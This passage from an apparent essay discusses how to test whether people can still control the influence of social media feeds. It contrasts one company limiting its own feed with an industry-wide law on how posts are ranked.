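The test could also give different results for one company and for the whole industry. If Instagram made its feed less influential and users moved to TikTok, Instagram's managers would have controlled their own feed without reducing the total influence of feeds. Testing control over the whole industry would require a decision that covered every large platform, such as a law limiting how they rank posts. If the platforms complied and the total influence of their feeds still kept growing, that would be much stronger evidence of a process that people could no longer control.
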